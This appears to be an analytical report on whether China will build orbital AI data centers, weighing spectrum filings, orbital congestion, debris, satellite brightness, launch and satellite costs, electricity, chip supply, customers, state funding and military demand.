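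To stop governments from hoarding frequencies, the ITU sets deadlines. An operator has seven years from the filing to put a first working satellite in one of its orbits and keep it there for 90 days. For large constellations in the main commercial bands, it must deploy 10% of the satellites within nine years of filing, half within twelve and all of them within fourteen. If it falls short, the ITU cuts the number of satellites it allows in proportion. For example, an operator with 5% of its satellites in orbit after nine years keeps the right to half the number it asked for.

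In late December 2025, China filed for about 200,000 satellites, nearly all of them in two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 each. A newly founded radio-spectrum institute in Xiong'an, near Beijing, is responsible for both. China would need to have its first satellite in orbit by the end of 2032, about 20,000 by the end of 2034 and the full number by the end of 2039. It launched 371 payloads of all kinds in 2025.

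The filings are weak evidence that China will build 200,000 satellites, although some coverage treated them as a plan to do so. Filing costs little, and a country can file without the money to build the satellites or the rockets to launch them. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, which is little indication of how many it will launch. The Chinese filings do show that the government wants an early place in line and is thinking about constellations far larger than Guowang. They don't show that the satellites would carry AI computers, and CASC did not make the two big filings.

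A filing also does not reserve an orbit. The ITU manages radio interference, and no international body assigns places in low orbit, so two countries can register constellations at the same altitude. The ITU's system does not cover laser links, so an orbital data center that sends most of its data by laser would need fairly little spectrum, mainly for control signals and backup links to the ground.

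China filed for Guowang in September 2020, so it needs about 1,300 of the constellation's satellites in orbit by September 2029. With around 235 there now, it would need nearly 120 more launches of nine satellites each, or about 40 a year. The deadline gives the government a legal reason to put Guowang ahead of computing satellites for most of CASC's five-year period. The December filings add no such pressure before 2032.

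### Traffic in the dawn-dusk orbit

There is a lot of space in low orbit, but at any given altitude all dawn-dusk satellites share nearly the same ring.

A gigawatt of Chinese data center satellites would fit in the orbital ring if no other satellites used it. At an altitude of 750 kilometers, the ring is about 44,700 kilometers long. If CASC spread 10,000 satellites over the 100-kilometer altitude band that Beijing has chosen, in 21 layers five kilometers apart, each layer would hold about 476 satellites, roughly 94 kilometers apart.

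Other companies want the same sunlit orbits. Starcloud has asked the US regulator to approve up to 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin 51,600, according to Marcy, and half of SpaceX's proposed million satellites would be in sun-synchronous orbits. If 88,000 more satellites joined the Chinese ones in that band, the gaps between satellites would shrink to less than 10 kilometers, which a satellite covers in just over a second.

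Satellites that follow one another around the ring move at nearly the same speed, so they approach each other slowly. Satellites in other sun-synchronous orbits, including the mid-morning ones that China's camera satellites use, are a greater danger because they cross the ring near the poles at several kilometers a second.

Satellite operators avoid collisions mainly by sharing their satellites' positions and planned maneuvers, but China and the United States do this badly. In December 2025, SpaceX complained that a satellite launched by a Chinese commercial rocket had passed about 200 meters from a Starlink satellite without prior coordination. With tens of thousands of satellites on each side, occasional messages would not be enough. A permanent system for exchanging orbital data with SpaceX would be a good sign that CASC was preparing for a large fleet.

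### Debris and re-entry

Large solar panels are large targets. Marcy cites more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimeters across in low orbit, most of them too small to track and therefore impossible to dodge. The expected number of hits on a fleet is roughly

hits per year = d × v × t × A / 2

In this formula, d is the number of pieces per cubic kilometer, v their speed relative to the satellites, t the number of seconds in a year and A the total panel area. The factor of two is there because debris rarely hits a flat panel head-on. If a million pieces were spread evenly between 200 and 2,000 kilometers and hit at 10 kilometers a second, the 5.6 square kilometers of panels in Turyshev's base case would be hit about 700 times a year. With 10,000 satellites, about 7% would be hit each year. The true number at 700 to 800 kilometers could be higher, because debris is especially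 dense there.

Most hits would only punch through a thin panel and knock out a few cells. The International Space Station has survived more than 1,400 recorded impacts, most of which left pits and other surface damage, Marcy writes. But a hit on a coolant pipe or the computer could end the mission. A one-kilogram object moving at 10 kilometers a second has 50 million joules of energy, about as much as 12 kilograms of TNT releases.

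Marcy worries most about a chain reaction known as the Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from one collision cause further collisions until a whole band of altitudes becomes dangerous. He thinks kilometer-wide structures would make this more likely because they would struggle to dodge even objects that radar can track. A fleet of smaller satellites could dodge those objects. In Turyshev's base case, the panels of a 100-kilowatt satellite would cover a square about 24 meters on a side.

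Beijing's choice of a 700-to-800-kilometer altitude makes satellite failures more serious. A dead satellite can stay up there for many decades, while at 500 kilometers the thin upper atmosphere usually drags it down within several years. McDowell estimates in Aviation Week that about 1.2% of all Starlinks failed before they re-entered. If CASC's satellites failed at the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 would leave about 120 dead ones in the band, each with more than 500 square meters of panels. Dead satellites would fall out of a lower orbit sooner, but working ones would spend more time in the Earth's shadow.

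Used upper stages are another risk. In August 2024, the upper stage of the Long March 6A that launched the first Qianfan satellites broke up at around 800 kilometers and left more than 300 trackable pieces. On the Long March 10B's first flight, CASC made the upper stage safe after it released its payload, which normally means venting leftover fuel so the stage can't explode. Over 2,000 launches, one breakup per hundred would create 20 such debris clouds. CASC would do better to bring every upper stage straight back into the atmosphere.

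The satellites must eventually come down too. Replacing them every five years would take at least 425 Long March 10B launches a year to maintain the gigawatt of capacity. In the NOAA simulation that van Berkel cites, dust from burning satellites gathered toward the poles at altitudes of 10 to 30 kilometers, and the warming higher up made the springtime ozone hole less severe. Nobody has tested the effect at this scale, and SpaceX's plans would burn up about a hundred times as much material.

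### How bright the satellites would be

Marcy estimates that a 5-gigawatt orbital data center, built as a single structure with solar panels four kilometers on a side and orbiting at about 500 kilometers, would outshine Venus. He starts from a Starlink satellite with 105 square meters of panels, which has a magnitude of 6 to 7.5, just too faint to see without a telescope. (On the astronomers' scale, lower numbers are brighter, and five magnitudes are a factor of 100.) The data center has about 140,000 times the area, so it would be about 13 magnitudes brighter, or −5.5 to −7.

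China is unlikely to build anything like that by 2030. By the same scaling, a single 1-gigawatt structure would be about 1.7 magnitudes fainter, roughly as bright as Venus. A 100-kilowatt satellite would be about magnitude 4 to 6 at Marcy's altitude and somewhat fainter at 750 kilometers, so people would see many of these satellites only under dark skies. With 10,000 of them in the ring, nearly 1,500 would be above the horizon at once when it passed overhead at dusk or dawn, though most would be low in the sky and faint.

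The estimate depends on the satellites reflecting light the way Starlinks do. Their panels would face the Sun, so at sunset someone directly below would see them almost edge-on, and most of the light would come from struts, corners and the spacecraft's body. Marcy's figures are too high if these parts grow more slowly than the panels, and too low if the builders skip the visors and other measures SpaceX uses to dim its satellites.

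Marcy also overstates how long the structures would hide stars. He gives the time as minutes in his abstract and several seconds in his text, but a structure four kilometers wide moving at 7.6 kilometers a second would cover a star for about half a second.

Astronomers would have other problems. Van Berkel notes that a radio telescope in Europe has picked up unintended signals from Starlink satellites, and that 100 kilowatts of infrared from each computing satellite would be a major problem for infrared astronomy. Builders can shield electronics and darken reflective surfaces, but they can't remove the infrared glow, because the satellites shed their heat by emitting infrared.

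## What it would cost, who would pay and what China's AI would gain

A gigawatt of computing needs the same chips in orbit as on the ground. The owner of a data center on the ground also pays for a building, a grid connection, cooling and electricity. A data center in orbit instead requires a satellite and its launch, and the owner has to buy both again about every five years.

### What a gigawatt costs on the ground

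Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $35 to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, including $0.6 billion for electricity. Five years of free solar power would therefore save $3 billion. Avoiding the electrical equipment, cooling, land and buildings would save far more, $26 to $40 billion by his figures.

That estimate is probably too high. Van Berkel attributes 35 to 40% of the construction cost to computing hardware, but the Epoch AI analysis he cites as his source puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning such a center. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, with 170 megawatts for its computers, cost $6.4 billion including chips, or about $38,000 per kilowatt. If servers account for 60% of that, the remaining parts, which a satellite would replace, cost about $15,000 per kilowatt.

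### What the two cost studies found

Van Berkel treats launch as a minor expense. He expects a price of $200 per kilogram on Starship, or $2 billion for 10,000 tons. He finds inference in orbit promising, but estimates that training a leading model there would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground.

However, he doesn't include the price of the satellites, and he takes the 10,000-ton figure from Musk. Turyshev's example uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or 40,000 tons for a gigawatt. Launching that much would cost $8 billion at $200 per kilogram. The near-term target for China's next reusable rockets is about $2,960 per kilogram, Zhang Yushuo reports, and at that price the launches would cost $118 billion. Even that target is far below the earlier Chinese price, which *Orbital geopolitics*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, put at about $21,000 per kilogram before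 any Chinese company had recovered a booster.

Turyshev does include the satellites. He leaves out the chips, since both places need them, and asks whether everything else is cheaper in orbit:

m(L + B) + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

Here m is the satellite's mass per kilowatt of computing, L the launch price per kilogram and B the satellite's construction cost per kilogram. C_link and C_ops are the costs of ground links and operations. C_ground is the cost of the facility on the ground, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt.

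At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, even if links and operations are free. Falcon 9's public launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram. Turyshev's ground costs are for the United States, but the estimate of $15,000 per kilowatt for Inner Mongolia falls within his range and gives a limit of $375 per kilogram.

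These limits don't account for failures or aging. Turyshev calculates that if 10% of satellites fail each year, each unit of computing delivered over five years costs 27% more. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, the satellites' work loses value, and the added cost rises to 93%.

### A worked example

Adding the chips back in gives a full comparison for one kilowatt:

cost per useful year = (m(L + B) + K) / Y

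K is the cost of the chips and servers. Y is the number of useful years, which is lower than the calendar years because satellites fail and chips become outdated. At Turyshev's annual rates of 10% for failure and 20% for obsolescence, a satellite designed for five years provides about 2.6 useful years. Servers on the ground become outdated just as fast, but technicians can repair them, so they provide about 3.2.

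The price of the satellite is the hardest number to estimate. A conventional one-ton communications satellite costs 200 to 300 million yuan, according to Xue Xiaobu, who chairs a satellite maker in Qingdao. At the roundtable Zhang covered, Xue said the industry wants to cut the price of a satellite to tens of millions of yuan soon and to single-digit millions later. CASC's Lingjing constellation has an average budget of 30 million yuan per satellite. The starting case below therefore assumes 30 million yuan per ton, and the cheap case assumes 5 million.

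For a data center on the ground, the example uses the Inner Mongolia figures, spreads the facility's cost over 15 years and sets the electricity price 30% below the American one, which is the average discount for Chinese industry according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. A kilowatt on the ground then costs about $9,900 per useful year.

| Case | Chips, satellite and launch, per kilowatt | Cost per useful year | Compared with the ground |
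|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: launch at $2,960 per kg, five-year life | $319,000 | $123,000 | 12 times |
| Satellite lasts ten years | $319,000 | $101,000 | 10 times |
| Launch falls to $200 per kg | $208,000 | $80,000 | 8 times |
| Satellite falls to 5 million yuan per ton | $171,000 | $66,000 | 7 times |
| Launch and satellite both fall | $60,000 | $23,000 | 2.4 times |
| Both fall and the satellite lasts ten years | $60,000 | $19,000 | 1.9 times |

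The price of the satellite affects the total cost most, though most public discussion is about rockets. Doubling the satellite's life helps least, because ten-year-old chips do little work compared with new ones. Making the satellite lighter would also help. At the 70 kilowatts per ton that SpaceX claims for its AI1 design, with cheap launches and cheap satellites, a data center in orbit would cost about 1.4 times as much as one on the ground.

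Even if satellites and launches were free, computing in orbit would save only about 12% in this example. The chips would then be the entire cost in orbit, and when a satellite failed, its chips would be lost.

This rough example leaves out ground stations and insurance, which would make orbit more expensive. The price of a computing satellite may also fall more slowly than Xue hopes. Zhang Yalin of the chipmaker Enflame said managing heat accounts for close to 30% of its cost, compared with 10 to 15% for an ordinary satellite. But orbit would compare better in the United States, where the ratio in the last row would fall from 1.9 to 1.5, assuming facilities at $40,000 per kilowatt and local running costs.

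### Song Zhengji's estimate

A researcher at CASC's main satellite builder, the China Academy of Space Technology, has reached a similar conclusion. Song Zhengji, of the academy's Beijing Institute of Spacecraft System Engineering, said in April 2026 that building computing capacity in space now costs about ten times as much as on the ground, and that it may take around ten years for the costs to match, Yang Jie reports.

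The report doesn't say how Song arrived at the estimate or whether it includes chips. The starting case above gives nearly the same ratio, but that result depends heavily on the satellite price. The ratio would be 10 at 20 million yuan per ton and 17 at 50 million.

If the gap closed at a steady rate over ten years, the cost of orbital computing would fall by about 21% a year relative to computing on the ground. At the end of 2030, it would still be more than three times the cost on the ground. CASC would therefore be building its gigawatt about five years before it made economic sense, based on an estimate by an engineer in its own group.

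Musk is far more optimistic and predicts that orbit will become the cheapest place for AI by January 2029 at the latest. SpaceX is more cautious than Musk, its chief executive, in the filing for its stock-market listing, which says that the timeline for launching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine" (quoted by van Berkel).

Most other forecasts, including Deutsche Bank's, are closer to Song's. Zhang Yushuo reports that several institutions think space computing will become widely commercial once launches cost $200 per kilogram, and that many expect rockets to reach that price between 2030 and 2035. Song's date might be optimistic for China, because in the worked example cheap launches alone would leave computing in orbit eight times as expensive as on the ground.

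### Whether China needs the electricity

China's data centers used 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 18.1% more than the year before, according to the think tank CAICT. CAICT expects them to use 500 to 700 billion in 2030. Their use would have to grow about 20% a year to reach even the lower figure.

These numbers are less alarming when compared with the rest of China's power system. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that the country generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. Data centers used less than 2% of that electricity. China also plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's installed capacity.

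China can build power plants on the scale that its data centers require. In 2025 alone it added 315 gigawatts of solar panels, according to Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan. At 14% of their rated output, which is typical for China, those panels produce about 386 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Data centers would need 304 billion more kilowatt-hours in 2030 than in 2025 on CAICT's lower forecast, and 504 billion more on its higher one. Other users also want the new power, and solar farms need batteries or other power stations to cover the night.

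A gigawatt in orbit, by contrast, would supply only around 2% of what China's data centers will need in 2030.

Some places are still short of power. Li Ye, who heads an association for industrial innovation in Shanghai, told the roundtable that electricity is a hard constraint on data centers, especially in Shanghai, which has little renewable energy. That is a good reason to build them outside the city, in places such as Inner Mongolia, which has plenty of power. Data can travel there and back by optical cable in a few hundredths of a second.

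The case for putting data centers in orbit to avoid the grid is much stronger in the United States than in China. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to International Energy Agency figures that Yew and Wen cite. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings at Huawei's Inner Mongolia site have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. A Chinese AI company that wants a gigawatt of data center capacity by 2030 could start building on the ground in 2028 and finish in time.

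### Chips are the tighter limit

Huawei's site shows that chips hold China back instead. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the site's power from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. Together these match about 81,000 of NVIDIA's H100s, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

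The site is one of the largest AI data centers in China, yet it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls have left Huawei with fewer and weaker chips. Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of NVIDIA's H100, while NVIDIA's newer B200 has about two and a half times the H100's performance. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that, counting both the quality and number of chips, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing capacity as NVIDIA.

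The area around the site also has empty racks, nearly a quarter of the total at the reported occupancy rate of about 76% that Epoch AI uses. Developers there have built space and power faster than they have used them, while orbital data centers are supposed to solve a shortage of both.

Satellites would supply power for chips but wouldn't add to China's supply of chips. At the site's ratio of computing to power, a gigawatt of Huawei chips in orbit would match around 480,000 H100s, or a little over 40% of Colossus 2. China's AI companies would gain from the move only if those chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of power. If they could run on the ground, moving them to orbit would lose some capacity, since nobody can repair a chip there.

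The best reply is that the chip shortage may ease before orbital computing becomes affordable. One of Huawei's main problems is a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's lead in usable memory of this kind to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. Huawei's chips also need more power than NVIDIA's for the same work, so once China has enough of them, it will need a great deal of electricity. Developing rockets, satellite factories and cooling systems takes about a decade, so China would start years late if it waited until it had plenty of chips.

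This is a sound argument for a test program, which needs few chips, but not for launching hundreds of thousands of scarce chips by 2030. Epoch AI still expects an 11-fold gap in 2028, and it expects NVIDIA's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same two years.

China also has cheaper ways to get more from the chips it owns. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's forum that the Five-Year Plan calls for a national network to send jobs to underused data centers and for moving companies onto large public clouds. CAICT puts China's cloud utilization rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The rate seems to measure how much organizations rely on shared clouds rather than how busy their machines are. But many small private data centers with a few chips each do tend to waste capacity,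 and using that capacity would help China's AI developers sooner than a satellite could.

### Who would buy the computing

Lu Jianhua, the Tsinghua professor who warned against launching before someone solves the heat problem, said in April that if nobody knows who will pay for computing in orbit or where the profit will come from, the industry will cause more trouble later the larger it grows. He also warned against simply copying Musk and piling up satellites.

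The most likely early customers are those who need satellite data quickly. Xie Hongjun, who runs the space computing business of the rocket maker i-Space, gave landslides as an example. A radar satellite that analyzes the terrain on board could warn people hours earlier than one that first sends its raw data to the ground, and the affected areas often have no other communications. Emergency agencies might well pay for such warnings. Yu Guobin, the SASTIND official, also lists ocean observation, aviation, shipping and polar research as uses.

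Some companies say this kind of satellite already pays for itself. Di Fengping, founder of 椭圆时空 (Tuoyuan Shikong), told the same newspaper that its satellites, which combine imaging, communications, navigation and onboard computing, can recover their cost in about two years. They are designed to last at least five. The company calculated the payback period itself while it was raising money, but the business is plausible because customers buy a finished service and don't need to care where the computing happens.

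Other markets are more distant. Liu Yaoqi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who described the cooling problem, imagines a fisherman asking a satellite where to find tuna, with the app's developer taking perhaps 10% as a fee. Liu expects this in 10 or 20 years, but the satellites last only five.

ADA Space has signed two of the better-known agreements. One, announced in June 2026, lets Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, use the Three-Body constellation, according to China in Space's *ADA Space Signs Strategic AI Agreement With Tencent*. The other, an April agreement with the Shanghai Meteorological Bureau, covers weather forecasting, especially short-term typhoon modeling. The article gives no price, volume of work or minimum purchase for either.

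Tencent's agreement suggests that it wants to learn about orbital computing, and perhaps keep up with Alibaba, whose Qwen3 model had already run on the satellites. Tencent is very unlikely to have signed because it needed the capacity, since the constellation had 12 satellites at the time, which together had about as much computing power as one modern AI chip. A contract to buy a fixed amount of computing each year would be much stronger evidence of demand.

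It isn't clear how sellers would charge. Orient Space Computing wants to bill by the token for its Pearl Constellation, but Li Ye doubts that charging by the token suits computing in orbit, where some jobs are short bursts and others run for a long time. Li also expects more customers to come from the Middle East and Southeast Asia. These customers would need rules on which country's laws apply to data that crosses several borders on the way to a satellite and back.

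### State money and ADA Space's finances

Until customers appear, most of the money will probably come from the state. MERICS examined 100 Chinese space companies and found direct government money in about 48% of their funding rounds and state-linked investment funds in about 50%. Only 24% of the companies disclosed no state-linked funding.

Much of the support comes from local governments. Beijing's Haidian district is planning a 100-billion-yuan cluster for 200 commercial space companies, and Shanghai is offering 300 million yuan in subsidies, according to MERICS. Governments in Zhejiang own 51% of the company behind Lingjing. Li Ye has suggested extending China's "computing vouchers", which subsidize the use of data centers on the ground, to computers in orbit. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's forum that the Five-Year Plan also supports government purchases of computing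 services, though he doesn't say whether that could include satellites.

This money could easily pay for test satellites and a few medium-sized constellations, but not for a gigawatt. In the starting case of the worked example, a gigawatt would cost $319 billion, around 70 times Lingjing's whole budget, and most of it would need replacing after five years. Even with cheap satellites and launches, it would cost $60 billion.

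Schaefer writes that local governments raced to build data centers on the ground to meet official targets, often without regard to demand, and that the Five-Year Plan tries to stop this. Cities that compete for space computing projects could overbuild again, with hardware that nobody can move or resell.

ADA Space's losses were growing when it applied to list in Hong Kong, according to Bamboo Works' *Riding on the space fever, Adaspace eyes Hong Kong listing*. One customer in Sichuan, its home province, accounted for 73% of revenue, and the company planned to start offering computing services only in 2028. That left it dependent on one buyer's budget and on investors' willingness to keep funding it. Now that ADA Space is listed, it has to publish regular accounts, which may show when computing starts to bring in significant revenue.

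### The armed forces

The military has the best reason to pay for orbital computing while it is still expensive, because an officer tracking a ship cares more about getting its position in seconds than about the cost of the calculation. MERICS also cites China's limited control over ground networks outside its borders as one reason for building satellite networks. A satellite that processes its own images and passes the results along by laser depends less on foreign ground stations.

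MERICS found that Starlink's role in Ukraine surprised China's military and made a Chinese satellite internet more urgent. The Guowang constellation could give drones and mobile units fast connections, and computers would be a natural addition to such satellites. But the MERICS report is about communications, so it is only indirect evidence of military demand for computing. The American institute NSDPI makes a more direct connection by placing the Three-Body constellation within China's military-space doctrine.

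Military demand makes China more likely to keep flying computing satellites even if commercial customers don't appear. But it does little to justify gigawatt-scale data centers, because finding ships and missiles in sensor data is in-orbit processing, which needs far less power.
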